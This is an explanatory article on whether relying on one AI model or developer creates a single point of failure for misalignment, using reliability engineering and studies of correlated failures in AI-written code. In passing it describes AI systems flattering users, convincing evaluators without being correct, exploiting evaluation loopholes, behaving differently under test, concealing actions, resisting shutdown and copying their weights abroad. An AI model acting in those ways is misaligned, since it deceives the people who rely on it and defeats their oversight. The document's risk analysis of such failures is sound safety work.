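# Centralized control of AI as a single point of failure for misalignment

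## What is a single point of failure in AI?

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail, such as the only power line into a hospital. In AI, the term refers to a worry about centralization. If one AI system, or one developer's systems, ran a country's military, economic and administrative functions, there might be nothing independent that could notice a flaw in the AI's goals, limit its effects or replace the AI. The opposite worry is that each additional powerful AI system is another that could go wrong, and a single bad one may be enough to cause a disaster. Which worry should weigh more depends largely on how AI systems fail and whether they fail together.

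### One set of weights, many instances

An AI system is built around a model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set them. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. Finally, they connect the model to other software. With a browser, a memory and the ability to run code, it becomes an agent, which can pursue a task over many steps.

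Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason few organizations train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Copying a trained model costs very little. Its weights are stored in a file, which the developer can load onto as many machines as it can pay for. Each running copy is called an instance, and thousands can run at once. Instances differ in their instructions, documents and tools, but they all have the same weights. A tendency that training has put into the weights is therefore present in every instance, even if only some encounter the situation that triggers it.

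Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. An ordinary arithmetic error or a server crash is not misalignment. "Goal" here means what the system's behaviour steadily tends towards, and does not imply an inner life. Nobody writes these tendencies down line by line, and developers cannot fully predict which ones training will produce.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways AI can become misaligned. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. The model may also draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, as would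 every copy of that agent.

A milder case reached the public in spring 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable. *AI in Government*, by the pseudonymous blogger prue (2025), recounts OpenAI's explanation that it had changed the reward signal to include users' up and down votes and had no specific pre-release test for this kind of failure. An AI adviser that learns to please its operator is a nuisance in a chat window, but prue argues that in a ministry it could degrade decisions for a long time before anyone saw why.

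### Redundancy, diversity and the loss of Ariane 5

The entry *single-point failure* (2015) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the term as a system failure "caused by the failure of only one of its constituent items". The usual defence is redundancy, which means having more components than the task needs so that one can fail without the whole system failing. The International Atomic Energy Agency allows the spare components to be "identical or diverse". The choice matters because several components can fail together if they share a cause, such as a design error. Diversity is meant to make this common-cause failure less likely by using redundant components that differ in design, for instance in their working principle, their manufacturer or the team that built them.

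The European rocket Ariane 5 had redundancy without diversity in its guidance system. Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software measured the rocket's attitude and movement. One was active and the other was on standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby unit as soon as it detected that the active one had failed.

On the maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, both units stopped about 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. Lions, Lübeck and colleagues (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry, traced the sequence step by step:

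- The software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which can hold nothing larger than 32,767.
- That software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, whose early trajectory was different. Ariane 5 had a considerably higher horizontal velocity at that stage, and the number did not fit.
- The specification required a unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. The backup unit did so first. The active unit did the same one data cycle later, 72 milliseconds at most, for the same reason.
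- The main computer, with no working unit to switch to, read the diagnostic pattern coming from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position. The rocket veered, began to break up and destroyed itself.

The calculation that caused the error served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and had protected four of them. The velocity figure was one of the three they left unprotected, because they believed it had a large margin of safety.

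The case is useful because the hardware was fine. The error switched off what the inquiry called "two still healthy critical units". Lions and colleagues attributed this to a habit, within the Ariane programme, of planning only for random hardware failures. An identical backup is a sensible defence against those, since a cracked circuit in one unit doesn't make the other more likely to fail. But a design error is present in both units from the start. Ariane 5's two guidance units shared one software design, which was the single point of failure.

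The University of Idaho textbook chapter *Common cause failures* says that such failures undermine the benefits of redundancy by reintroducing a single point of failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from the operating record of commercial reactors that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems. Still, not every backup has to be different. NASA requires its space systems to tolerate at least one failure without catastrophe, but leaves it to the design and safety analysis to determine whether the redundancy should be "similar or dissimilar".

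In AI, the closest equivalent to Ariane's second guidance unit is a second instance of the same model, used to check or back up the first. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for a failure in which one unusual input can make all the language-model agents in a group fail at once. The risk is highest when the agents are all instances of the same base model.

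### Four kinds of centralization

People who worry about "centralized AI" may mean any of four arrangements, and a country can have one without the others.

Many institutions may rely on the same model, or on models so similar that they fail together. This is a monoculture, and it can arise without anyone planning it. prue points out that the computing power, data and talent needed for a leading model favour a handful of rich companies, so buyers who choose freely can still end up with the same supplier. Every bank and ministry using the same model would then share any flaw in its weights, even though each would keep its own staff, its own rules and, at least formally, its freedom to switch.

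One developer may also supply several different models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, counts this as a protection because providers' model families have different failure modes. That seems partly right, but models from one company are likely to share data, training methods and the people who decide what to test for, and a fault in any of these could affect all the models. The company can also withdraw a model, which affects everyone who uses it on the same day.

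In a centralized project, only one organization in a country or alliance trains frontier models. This definition covers who builds the models and implies little about how people use them. Such a project could train three different models and keep them in separate departments, while a country with five competing developers could run its entire government on one model. But a centralized project has no domestic competitor with its own frontier model, its own experts and its own reasons to scrutinize the project's models.

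Finally, one platform may serve many state functions. A platform here means the software that joins an agency's data, permissions and AI models, and through which officials act. prue names Palantir and Anduril, two American national security technology contractors, as firms in this position, and warns that Palantir-like companies create a new dependency as they become entrenched across agencies and build other companies' models into their products. A shared platform can give AI access to many agencies' systems. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a deployment that affect how bad a loss of control could be: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has to affect the world, and what it has authority to do. A platform that connected tax records, payments and military logistics would rate high on all three, even if it ran a different model for each function.

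prue adds a layer below these, the chips. Most advanced AI runs on processors from one company, NVIDIA, and a flaw in their firmware or a break in supply could disable many systems together. There is a precedent for dealing with that. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Department of Defense required that at least two separate plants be able to make its critical electronic components. But chips have no goals, and a shortage of them is mainly an outage problem.

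*Underwriting the Agent Economy* distinguishes a single point of failure from two other kinds of shared exposure. One is correlation, where an outside event, such as a court ruling that widens developers' liability, raises losses across otherwise independent users. The other is systemic risk, which arises when agents interact.

### Detecting, containing, replacing

A redundant system can protect against a misaligned model by detecting its misbehaviour, containing it, or replacing the model. A system that is good at one of these may be useless at another.

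On Ariane 5, each unit detected and reported its own error, but the replacement had the same defect. With a misaligned model, detection is usually the harder part. The checker needs different blind spots from the model it checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) deals with software production in which generative models write, defend and test the code; if the same model does all three, every stage is likely to miss the same class of defect. A checker does not have to be as capable as the model, though. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, recommends human review and fixed rules alongside AI judges with a different training history.

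Containment means limiting what a misaligned system can do after it starts to misbehave. This often doesn't require a second AI. A cap on payments, a network with no outside connection, and an official who must countersign orders all limit damage, provided the model can't change these controls. Other AI systems might help by guarding resources the misaligned one would need, but this is much more demanding than reading its output.

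Replacement requires a system that can take over the actual work, with the right data and staff who know how to use it. The IAEA warns that a failure in a backup may go unnoticed until someone uses the backup in a test or an emergency. An alternative model that a ministry has under contract but has never run could have such a hidden failure. A replacement that shares the original's flaw may keep the office running through a power cut without protecting it from misalignment.

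### Why misalignment is unlike an outage

Organizations have learned most of what they know about backup from outages. During an outage, requests go unanswered and staff notice, probably within minutes. A reasonable remedy is to add more copies of the same system, such as identical instances in a second data centre.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), its guidance on digital control systems, distinguishes two effects of a common-cause failure. The safety system may lose its ability to act, or it may act when nothing called for it, which the guidance terms "spurious operation". A misaligned model resembles the second case because it keeps working but does something no one asked for. However, a valve that opens by mistake has no goal, whereas misalignment, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, could lead a system to give false information, conceal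 what it has done or resist shutdown.

Testing is also less of a safeguard for AI than for rockets. Nobody had tested Ariane 5's guidance units on the rocket's own trajectory, and the inquiry found that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. A rocket component behaves the same way in a realistic test as in flight, but this assumption has become less reliable for AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A misaligned model may therefore have an excellent record when an institution starts to depend on it.

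Restarting an AI system, or moving its work to another data centre, brings back the same weights and the same goals. Asking a second instance for its opinion may be worse than useless, because its agreement reassures people even though both may have the same flaw. According to Gradient Institute, correlated failure can be impossible to tell apart from genuine agreement. Instances can also work together, which failed guidance units cannot. Gradient Institute reports that in 2026, agents in training and testing at frontier laboratories, each meant to work alone, found one another and began cooperating without explicit instruction.

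The public can notice some misalignment for itself, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. The troubling case for a centralized system is a flaw that tests don't reveal, but that appears in every instance that meets certain conditions found only in real use.

Using a single model also has a serious advantage. An institution's experts can concentrate on that model, and once they understand a flaw, they can repair every instance with one corrected set of weights. With five models, they have five sets of weights to examine, and all five training processes have to come out right unless the other four models can stop one whose training went wrong.

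## When does a second AI system lower the risk, and when does it raise it?

A second AI system lowers the risk of disaster if disaster requires both systems to fail, and raises it if one failure is enough. Reliability engineers have formulas for both cases, based here on p, the probability that a given AI system becomes dangerously misaligned. Nobody knows p for any real system, so all the risk figures in this section are illustrative. They can show whether a risk rises or falls, but not how large it is.

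### Every system must fail, or one is enough

Suppose disaster happens only if every system fails, perhaps because each has to approve the others' important actions. If each of n systems fails independently with probability p, the chance that they all fail is pⁿ. With p = 0.1, the risk is 0.1 with one system and 0.001 with three.

Suppose any one of the systems could cause the disaster alone. Each stays safe with probability 1 − p, so all n stay safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the risk of disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three systems with p = 0.1, the risk is 0.271, nearly three times the risk from one system.

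The three systems are equally reliable in both calculations, but they are connected differently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a nuclear plant with two protection channels, either of which can order a shutdown on its own. A dangerous reactor keeps running only if both channels fail. A government could connect two AI systems in a similar way, so that a large payment or a military order goes ahead only when both agree. If either system could issue orders alone, the second formula would apply.

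Requiring agreement lets one faulty system block a legitimate action, and the chance that at least one does so follows the second formula. An unnecessary reactor shutdown mostly costs money, but a refusal could do far more harm to an army under attack. Majority voting is a compromise. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) calculates that if each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, a voting group of three has a 97% chance of masking any fault. A pair that shuts down on any disagreement has a 99% chance of being safe, but it shuts down more often.

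### What correlation does to each case

Both formulas assume that the systems fail independently, which is unlikely if they share training data or methods. The usual measure of dependence is the correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 when two systems fail independently, 1 when they always fail together, and negative when they fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and colleagues show that the chance of two programs failing together is the product of their separate chances plus a covariance, which measures how far their failures coincide. For two equally risky systems this becomes:

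P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both systems fail is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055. It is as if the two systems had the same outcome half the time and independent outcomes the other half.

If each system has a 0.1 chance of failing and the chance that both fail is 0.055, the chance that at least one fails is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.055 = 0.145. The joint chance is subtracted because adding the two separate chances counts it twice. If the systems were independent, the chance that at least one fails would be 0.19. Correlation between the failures therefore reduces the risk when one failure is enough to cause harm, though it increases the risk when harm requires both to fail.

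| Systems, each with p = 0.1 | Risk if all must fail | Risk if one failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two, independent | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Two, ρ = 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.145 |
| Two, ρ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Three, independent | 0.001 | 0.271 |

At ρ = 1, the second system doesn't change the risk in either case. This roughly describes a second instance with the same weights, at least for flaws in those weights. So someone who thinks one failure is enough has a reason to prefer similar models, since adding identical models creates few new ways to fail.

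Correlation matters even more when failures are rare. If p is one in a thousand, a second independent system cuts the risk of joint failure to one in a million. With ρ = 0.5, the risk falls only to about one in two thousand, because the p² term is negligible and the total is close to ρp. A developer who has made each system very reliable can therefore gain little from adding another, unless the two are also very different.

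### Why separately built systems fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers proposed giving the same specification to several teams and keeping the teams apart, hoping that their programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separation cannot guarantee independent failures, even if the teams never influence each other.

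Two coins can land tails together more often than independence predicts, even if neither affects the other. Say each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and someone picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would predict two tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6², which is 0.26, because a tail on one coin makes it more likely that the 60% condition is in force.

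In the software version, the condition is the input. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the proportion of all the programs that teams might have written that would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Whenever difficulty varies, separately built programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

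A small example from Littlewood and colleagues shows how much assuming independent failures can understate the risk. A program has five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of its use. Every version handles that input correctly, so all the failures fall on the four rare ones. A randomly chosen version fails with probability 0.0058. If versions failed independently, the chance of two failing together would be 0.0000336, but the true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. A second version still lowers the risk, but only by about a third.

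Eckhardt and Lee also looked at majority voting. They assumed a plausible spread of difficulties, with an average failure rate of two in ten thousand, and calculated how many versions would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion. Their model required seventeen, compared with five if versions failed independently. If more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely. In one of their examples, seven versions worked best, and adding more made the system worse, though still better than a single version.

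AI developers shape much of a model's behaviour through training, so different models may make the same errors because of their training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that several trained classifiers all get the same case wrong. If one training run produces a classifier that gets the case wrong with probability q, training t classifiers on separate samples of data lowers the chance that they all get it wrong to qᵗ. Retraining on the same sample is less reliable. Another run may avoid an error that came from random choices within the training process. But if the classifiers screen applicants and the sample contained no members of a rare group of qualified applicants, every classifier trained on it may reject that group.

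For misalignment, the equivalent of a difficult input is a situation in which most ways of training a model would produce bad behaviour. An example might be a task where false reports of success earn a higher reward than honest reports of failure. If misalignment is concentrated in a few such situations, separate developers could all train models that misbehave there. If each developer's mistakes are specific to its own training, the models should fail more independently. Which is closer to the truth has to be measured, because it can't be determined from theory or from the number of companies.

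### Building systems to be different

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams came from the same population and worked in broadly the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989) relaxed this assumption by letting a project assign different methods to different teams, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, and an input that is hard under method A may be easy under method B. The chance that both versions fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulty functions.

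Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose the second coin in the earlier example has the opposite bias, with a 60% chance of tails when the first coin has a 40% chance, and vice versa. The chance of two tails falls to 0.24, below the 0.25 that independence would give. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the result to hardware.

It is doubtful how far engineers can rely on negative correlation between failures. Littlewood and colleagues write that nobody could yet justify assuming it in a real application, and they call one experimental example rather contrived. Bishop reports a real mechanism from tests of faults in reactor protection programs. When one program failed it always produced a wrong 1, and when the other failed it always produced a wrong 0, so the two could never be wrong about the same input. But the programs failed in opposite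 directions by accident rather than by design.

A weaker conclusion seems more useful. Two different but equally good methods should do better on average than one method used twice, even if their difficulty functions are positively correlated. Littlewood and Miller found that when one working version is enough, the best plan is to spread the versions as evenly as possible across all the available methods. For example, a project building five versions with three methods should use two of the methods twice and the third once, rather than one method three times and the other two once each.

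This advice has limits. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for majority votes among three versions, and Littlewood and colleagues note that using different methods can even do worse than using a single one. A very unusual method may also produce programs so unreliable that a pair made with the better method would have been safer. Where one system's failure is enough to cause harm, negative correlation raises the risk. For example, two systems that each fail with probability 0.1 and never fail together give a risk of 0.2.

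*Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that hiring a second AI supplier changes the training procedure and perhaps the base model, but that different suppliers typically still use overlapping data. Adding a check that doesn't learn from data, such as a formal proof or a fixed program that looks for known faults, is a greater change. These checks can be independent of a learned model for the faults they cover, but none of them will catch a mistake in the specification.

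### The effective number of systems

A common summary of the loss from correlation is the effective number of systems. If N systems have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the formula is:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) borrows an idea from the statistician Leslie Kish, who worked on a similar problem in sampling. A pollster learns less from interviewing ten members of one family than from interviewing ten strangers.

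In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten judges by giving five language models two kinds of prompt, then had them decide which of two answers was better. The average correlation between the judges' errors (ρ) was 0.21. The formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, so the ten judges provided roughly as much statistical information as three or four independent ones. As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is about 4.8 here. If ρ were 0.5, no number of systems could provide more information than two independent ones.

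The effective number describes how much averaging the judges' answers reduces random error, not the chance that they all fail. Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The difference is serious for rare disasters. Two systems with ρ = 0.5 have an effective number of 1.33. If p is one in a thousand, putting 1.33 into the pⁿ formula gives a joint risk of one in ten thousand, but the exact formula gives about one in two thousand, five times as much. The effective number is therefore convenient for comparing groups of systems, but poor for estimating how likely a disaster is.

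An average correlation also doesn't show which models fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable. In AI oversight, the average could therefore be low even if a few models fail together on the cases that matter.

### Which case applies to misaligned AI?

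Real arrangements usually lie somewhere between the two formulas. Suppose there are two systems, and when only one of them goes wrong, the other stops it in time with probability s. If s = 1, disaster needs both to fail. If s = 0, one failure is enough. With p = 0.1 and independent failures, both fail with probability 0.01 and exactly one fails with probability 0.18, so the risk is:

0.01 + 0.18(1 − s)

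The risk with two systems equals the 0.1 risk from a single unchecked system when s is one half. So the second system lowers the risk if it would stop a misaligned partner more than half the time, and raises it if less often.

Correlation doesn't move this break-even point. With ρ = 0.5 the risk becomes 0.055 + 0.09(1 − s), which also equals 0.1 at one half. But correlation does reduce how much a second system changes the risk in either direction. If s = 0.9, two independent systems bring the risk down to 0.028 and two correlated ones to 0.064. If s = 0.2, the independent pair raises it to 0.154 and the correlated pair to 0.127. The calculation assumes that the two systems are equally risky and that disaster always follows if both fail. It suggests that diversity lowers the risk when the systems can usually stop each other and raises it when they usually can't.

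Much of s depends on speed. If a misaligned system skews tax audits over several months, others have time to notice and officials can reopen the cases. If it launches a weapon or copies its own weights to a computer abroad, it may be too late to stop the harm a few minutes later. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes reversibility, time-criticality and verifiability among its criteria for deciding how much an AI system should do without a person. These properties also help show which formula is closer to the truth, because they determine how long a mistake stays correctable and how easily anyone can spot it.

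The second system also needs to see what the first is doing and have some means of stopping it. A well-aligned model in the health ministry cannot stop a misaligned one in the defence ministry if it has no access to that ministry's records and no authority over its orders. Even a model with both might be too weak to contain a more capable one. A checker with full access may also miss the faults it is there to find. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes testing for this by comparing how often a checker misses the builder's own faults with how often it misses faults planted independently. Equal rates suggest that the checker is independent of the builder. If a checker misses 20% of the builder's faults and 5% of the planted ones, a ratio of four, its good record on planted faults is a poor guide to how it will do in use.

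Finally, p may change with the number of developers. Where both systems must fail, two independent systems are safer than one with p = 0.1 if each has p below about 0.32. Where one failure is enough, each needs p below about 0.05. If a careless newcomer adds a system with p = 0.3 to one with p = 0.1, and the two fail independently, the risk falls to 0.03 if both must fail but rises to 0.37 if one failure is enough.

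Competition could raise or lower p. Developers might rush their testing to keep up with a rival, or test more carefully because a rival would publicize their mistakes. Adding human guards can also change how people behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear sites may reduce security. He was concerned about common errors, guards shirking because they relied on each other, and managers taking more risks because they felt protected. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security force in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found support for two of these three mechanisms. A ministry could make the same mistake by relaxing its own checks after buying a second AI system.

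More developers also means more people who can decide to release a system. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if several well-meaning agents can each take an action alone, they will take it more often than is best for everyone, because only one of them has to overestimate the benefits. This resembles the case where one failure is enough, except that the failure is human misjudgement. Their result is one basis for the objection that several national projects mean several gambles.

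Safety measures can also change p and ρ together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for conventional programs, where testing makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. If every AI developer had to pass the same safety tests, p might fall, but the remaining flaws might be more alike because they would be the ones those tests miss. The tests could still be worth requiring. Two systems with p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5 have a risk of about 0.026 that both fail, compared with 0.01 for two independent systems with p = 0.1, but the risk that at least one fails is 0.074 instead of 0.19.

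Adding a second AI system may lower one risk to a country and raise another. If each system must approve the other's payments, a fraudulent transfer requires both to fail. But if both also run on machines with an outside connection, either could send its weights abroad without the other's approval.

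## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Independently written programs usually don't fail independently. Most of the evidence comes from N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

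By the 1980s engineers were already using separately written programs in flight controls and railway signals. The case for this assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) was the first rigorous test of that assumption.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program received up to 100 radar points, checked fifteen conditions (such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening wouldn't remove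 the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program. A version failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code that reworked the figures. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

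Knight and Leveson tested whether chance could explain the excess. The observed count was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected count, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the students made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. In other versions the errors looked unrelated. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that different errors could still cause failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases caused difficulty in several parts of the program. One would expect this from the Eckhardt–Lee model.

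### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) argued that the experiment had tested a careless form of the method. Knight and Leveson answered them in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics objected to the use of "classroom programmers", to an acceptance test of only 200 cases, and to a task so small that it left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson pointed out that UCLA had used students too. One Irvine programmer had more than ten years of professional experience, but that programmer's program failed together with one by a Virginia student who had none. The students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 cases were only a final screen. As for diversity, the six-page specification let the students choose their own algorithms, whereas UCLA's 64-page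 specification prescribed many of them.

Another dispute was over what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most versions make the same error. If their wrong answers differ, there is no majority and the system gives no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system meant to keep working has failed if it gives no answer. Which view is right depends on whether the system can stop safely, as a reactor can but an aircraft in flight may be unable to.

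The UCLA group also said its own results were different, because it had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed from six flight-control programs before acceptance. But a count of faults doesn't show whether the programs failed independently, and Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the group had tested this. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, did test it on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

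The critics were probably right that a more careful process helps. Bishop describes a later experiment that used a stricter form of the UCLA method and much more testing. Three of its programs voting together failed, on average, about one-thirteenth as often as a single program, compared with about a quarter as often in the NASA experiment. Bishop also suspects that the interceptor task exaggerates how often programs fail together. Many of its conditions are true if any group of radar points meets them, so a program that misjudges one group still gets the right answer if another group qualifies. This hides errors in every version on some inputs and exposes them all on others, so versions can fail together even if their internal errors are independent.

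Independent failure is hardest to establish in the systems whose safety most depends on it. US aviation authorities required critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at such low failure rates.

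### The same task, written by coding agents

N-version programming remained rare partly because each extra version cost about as much as the first. AI coding agents, which write and test software with little help, have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with agents in place of students. Twenty-three models, running in five agent systems, each attempted the original specification in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screening and went on to a million random tests.

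| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of a single version | about 700 | 387.44 |
| Average failures of three versions voting | about 40 | 130.99 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | less than 1 |

The last row is calculated from the versions' individual failure rates. In both experiments, voting removed most of the failures, but the groups of three still failed far more often than they would have if the versions had failed independently.

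Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful, but the average overstates the benefit. One program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173 each. Voting works very well against one unusually bad program, but it did much less to correct mistakes that many programs shared. About 68% of the groups of three never failed, but so did 56% of the single programs.

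The agents' programs also seem to have been more alike than the students'. Voting cut the students' failures by a factor of more than fifteen and the agents' by a factor of three. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs. Still, among the 21 agent programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different company's agent made only a modest difference. The failures were identical in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and in 55% of pairs from different ones.

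Most of the shared failures involved circles. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, a program needs to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger if the points lie nearly in a line. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Across the whole experiment, only 429 inputs caused two or more programs to fail, so the inputs must have been nearly the same for all three languages.

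A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allowed two ways of measuring an angle. The two are mathematically equivalent, but rounding made them give different answers in borderline cases. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems fair for the angle errors, but the circle mistake looks more like getting a hard piece of geometry wrong.

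### Which differences between versions matter

One task can't show how widespread the problem is. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five programming languages in response to three kinds of prompt: a plain request, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then took votes among groups of three or five of the remaining programs.

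On average, a single program had a 0.88 chance of passing every test for its problem. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44%.

| Groups of three | Share of the independent gain, all the same | Share of the independent gain, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
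| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

The choice of model mattered most, the language mattered less and the prompt hardly mattered at all. All twelve models gained more from voting with other models than from voting with further samples of their own work. An institution that asks one model three times with different prompts therefore gets little of the protection that three different models could give. It also matters which models are combined. Groups of three drawn from the least correlated pair achieved 59% of the independent gain.

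Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, than on ordinary inputs. Reading the code showed that different failures could have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. Measuring how often programs fail on the same tests can therefore make them look more diverse than they are.

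Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, suggested from the Knight–Leveson data that several average versions may well beat a good one. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found no combination that did better than their best model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone and 0.97 when paired with the strongest partner. For coding, this is a good reason to test the best single model before paying for several. Choosing a single model is harder for misalignment, because an institution would need to know which model was best aligned, and a hidden flaw may not show up in any test. The study left out the largest frontier models, and its stronger models tended to have more distinctive failures, so combinations of newer models might do better.

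### Flaws in a shared specification

Testing tends to remove programmers' slips and leave mistakes that come from the specification. Bishop reports that in one early experiment with reactor-shutdown software, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports a similar pattern among 20 programs. Most of the faults that several programs shared were trivial and easy to catch. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification caused both.

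Separate teams can help expose an ambiguity if they interpret it differently. In another reactor project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs whose only remaining faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one version, so comparing the versions could reveal them. Two versions shared the other two faults, which made them harder to spot. Writing several specifications might help, but Bishop warns that they may not be equivalent, so correct programs could disagree.

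A specification can also be clear but wrong. Every team that follows it correctly will produce the same bad result, so a vote among their programs won't reveal the error. The experiments with students and coding agents could not measure this problem because they compared each program with a reference program written to the same specification, so a program that correctly implemented a bad requirement would have counted as correct.

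Suppose a ministry tells AI systems from three companies to reduce the number of unresolved benefit claims. All three might reject valid claims, because a rejected claim counts as resolved. Their agreement would show that they understood the instruction the same way, but not that the ministry had asked for the right thing. To find the mistake, someone would have to check what happened to the claimants, using a measure of success that didn't come from the instruction.

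## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

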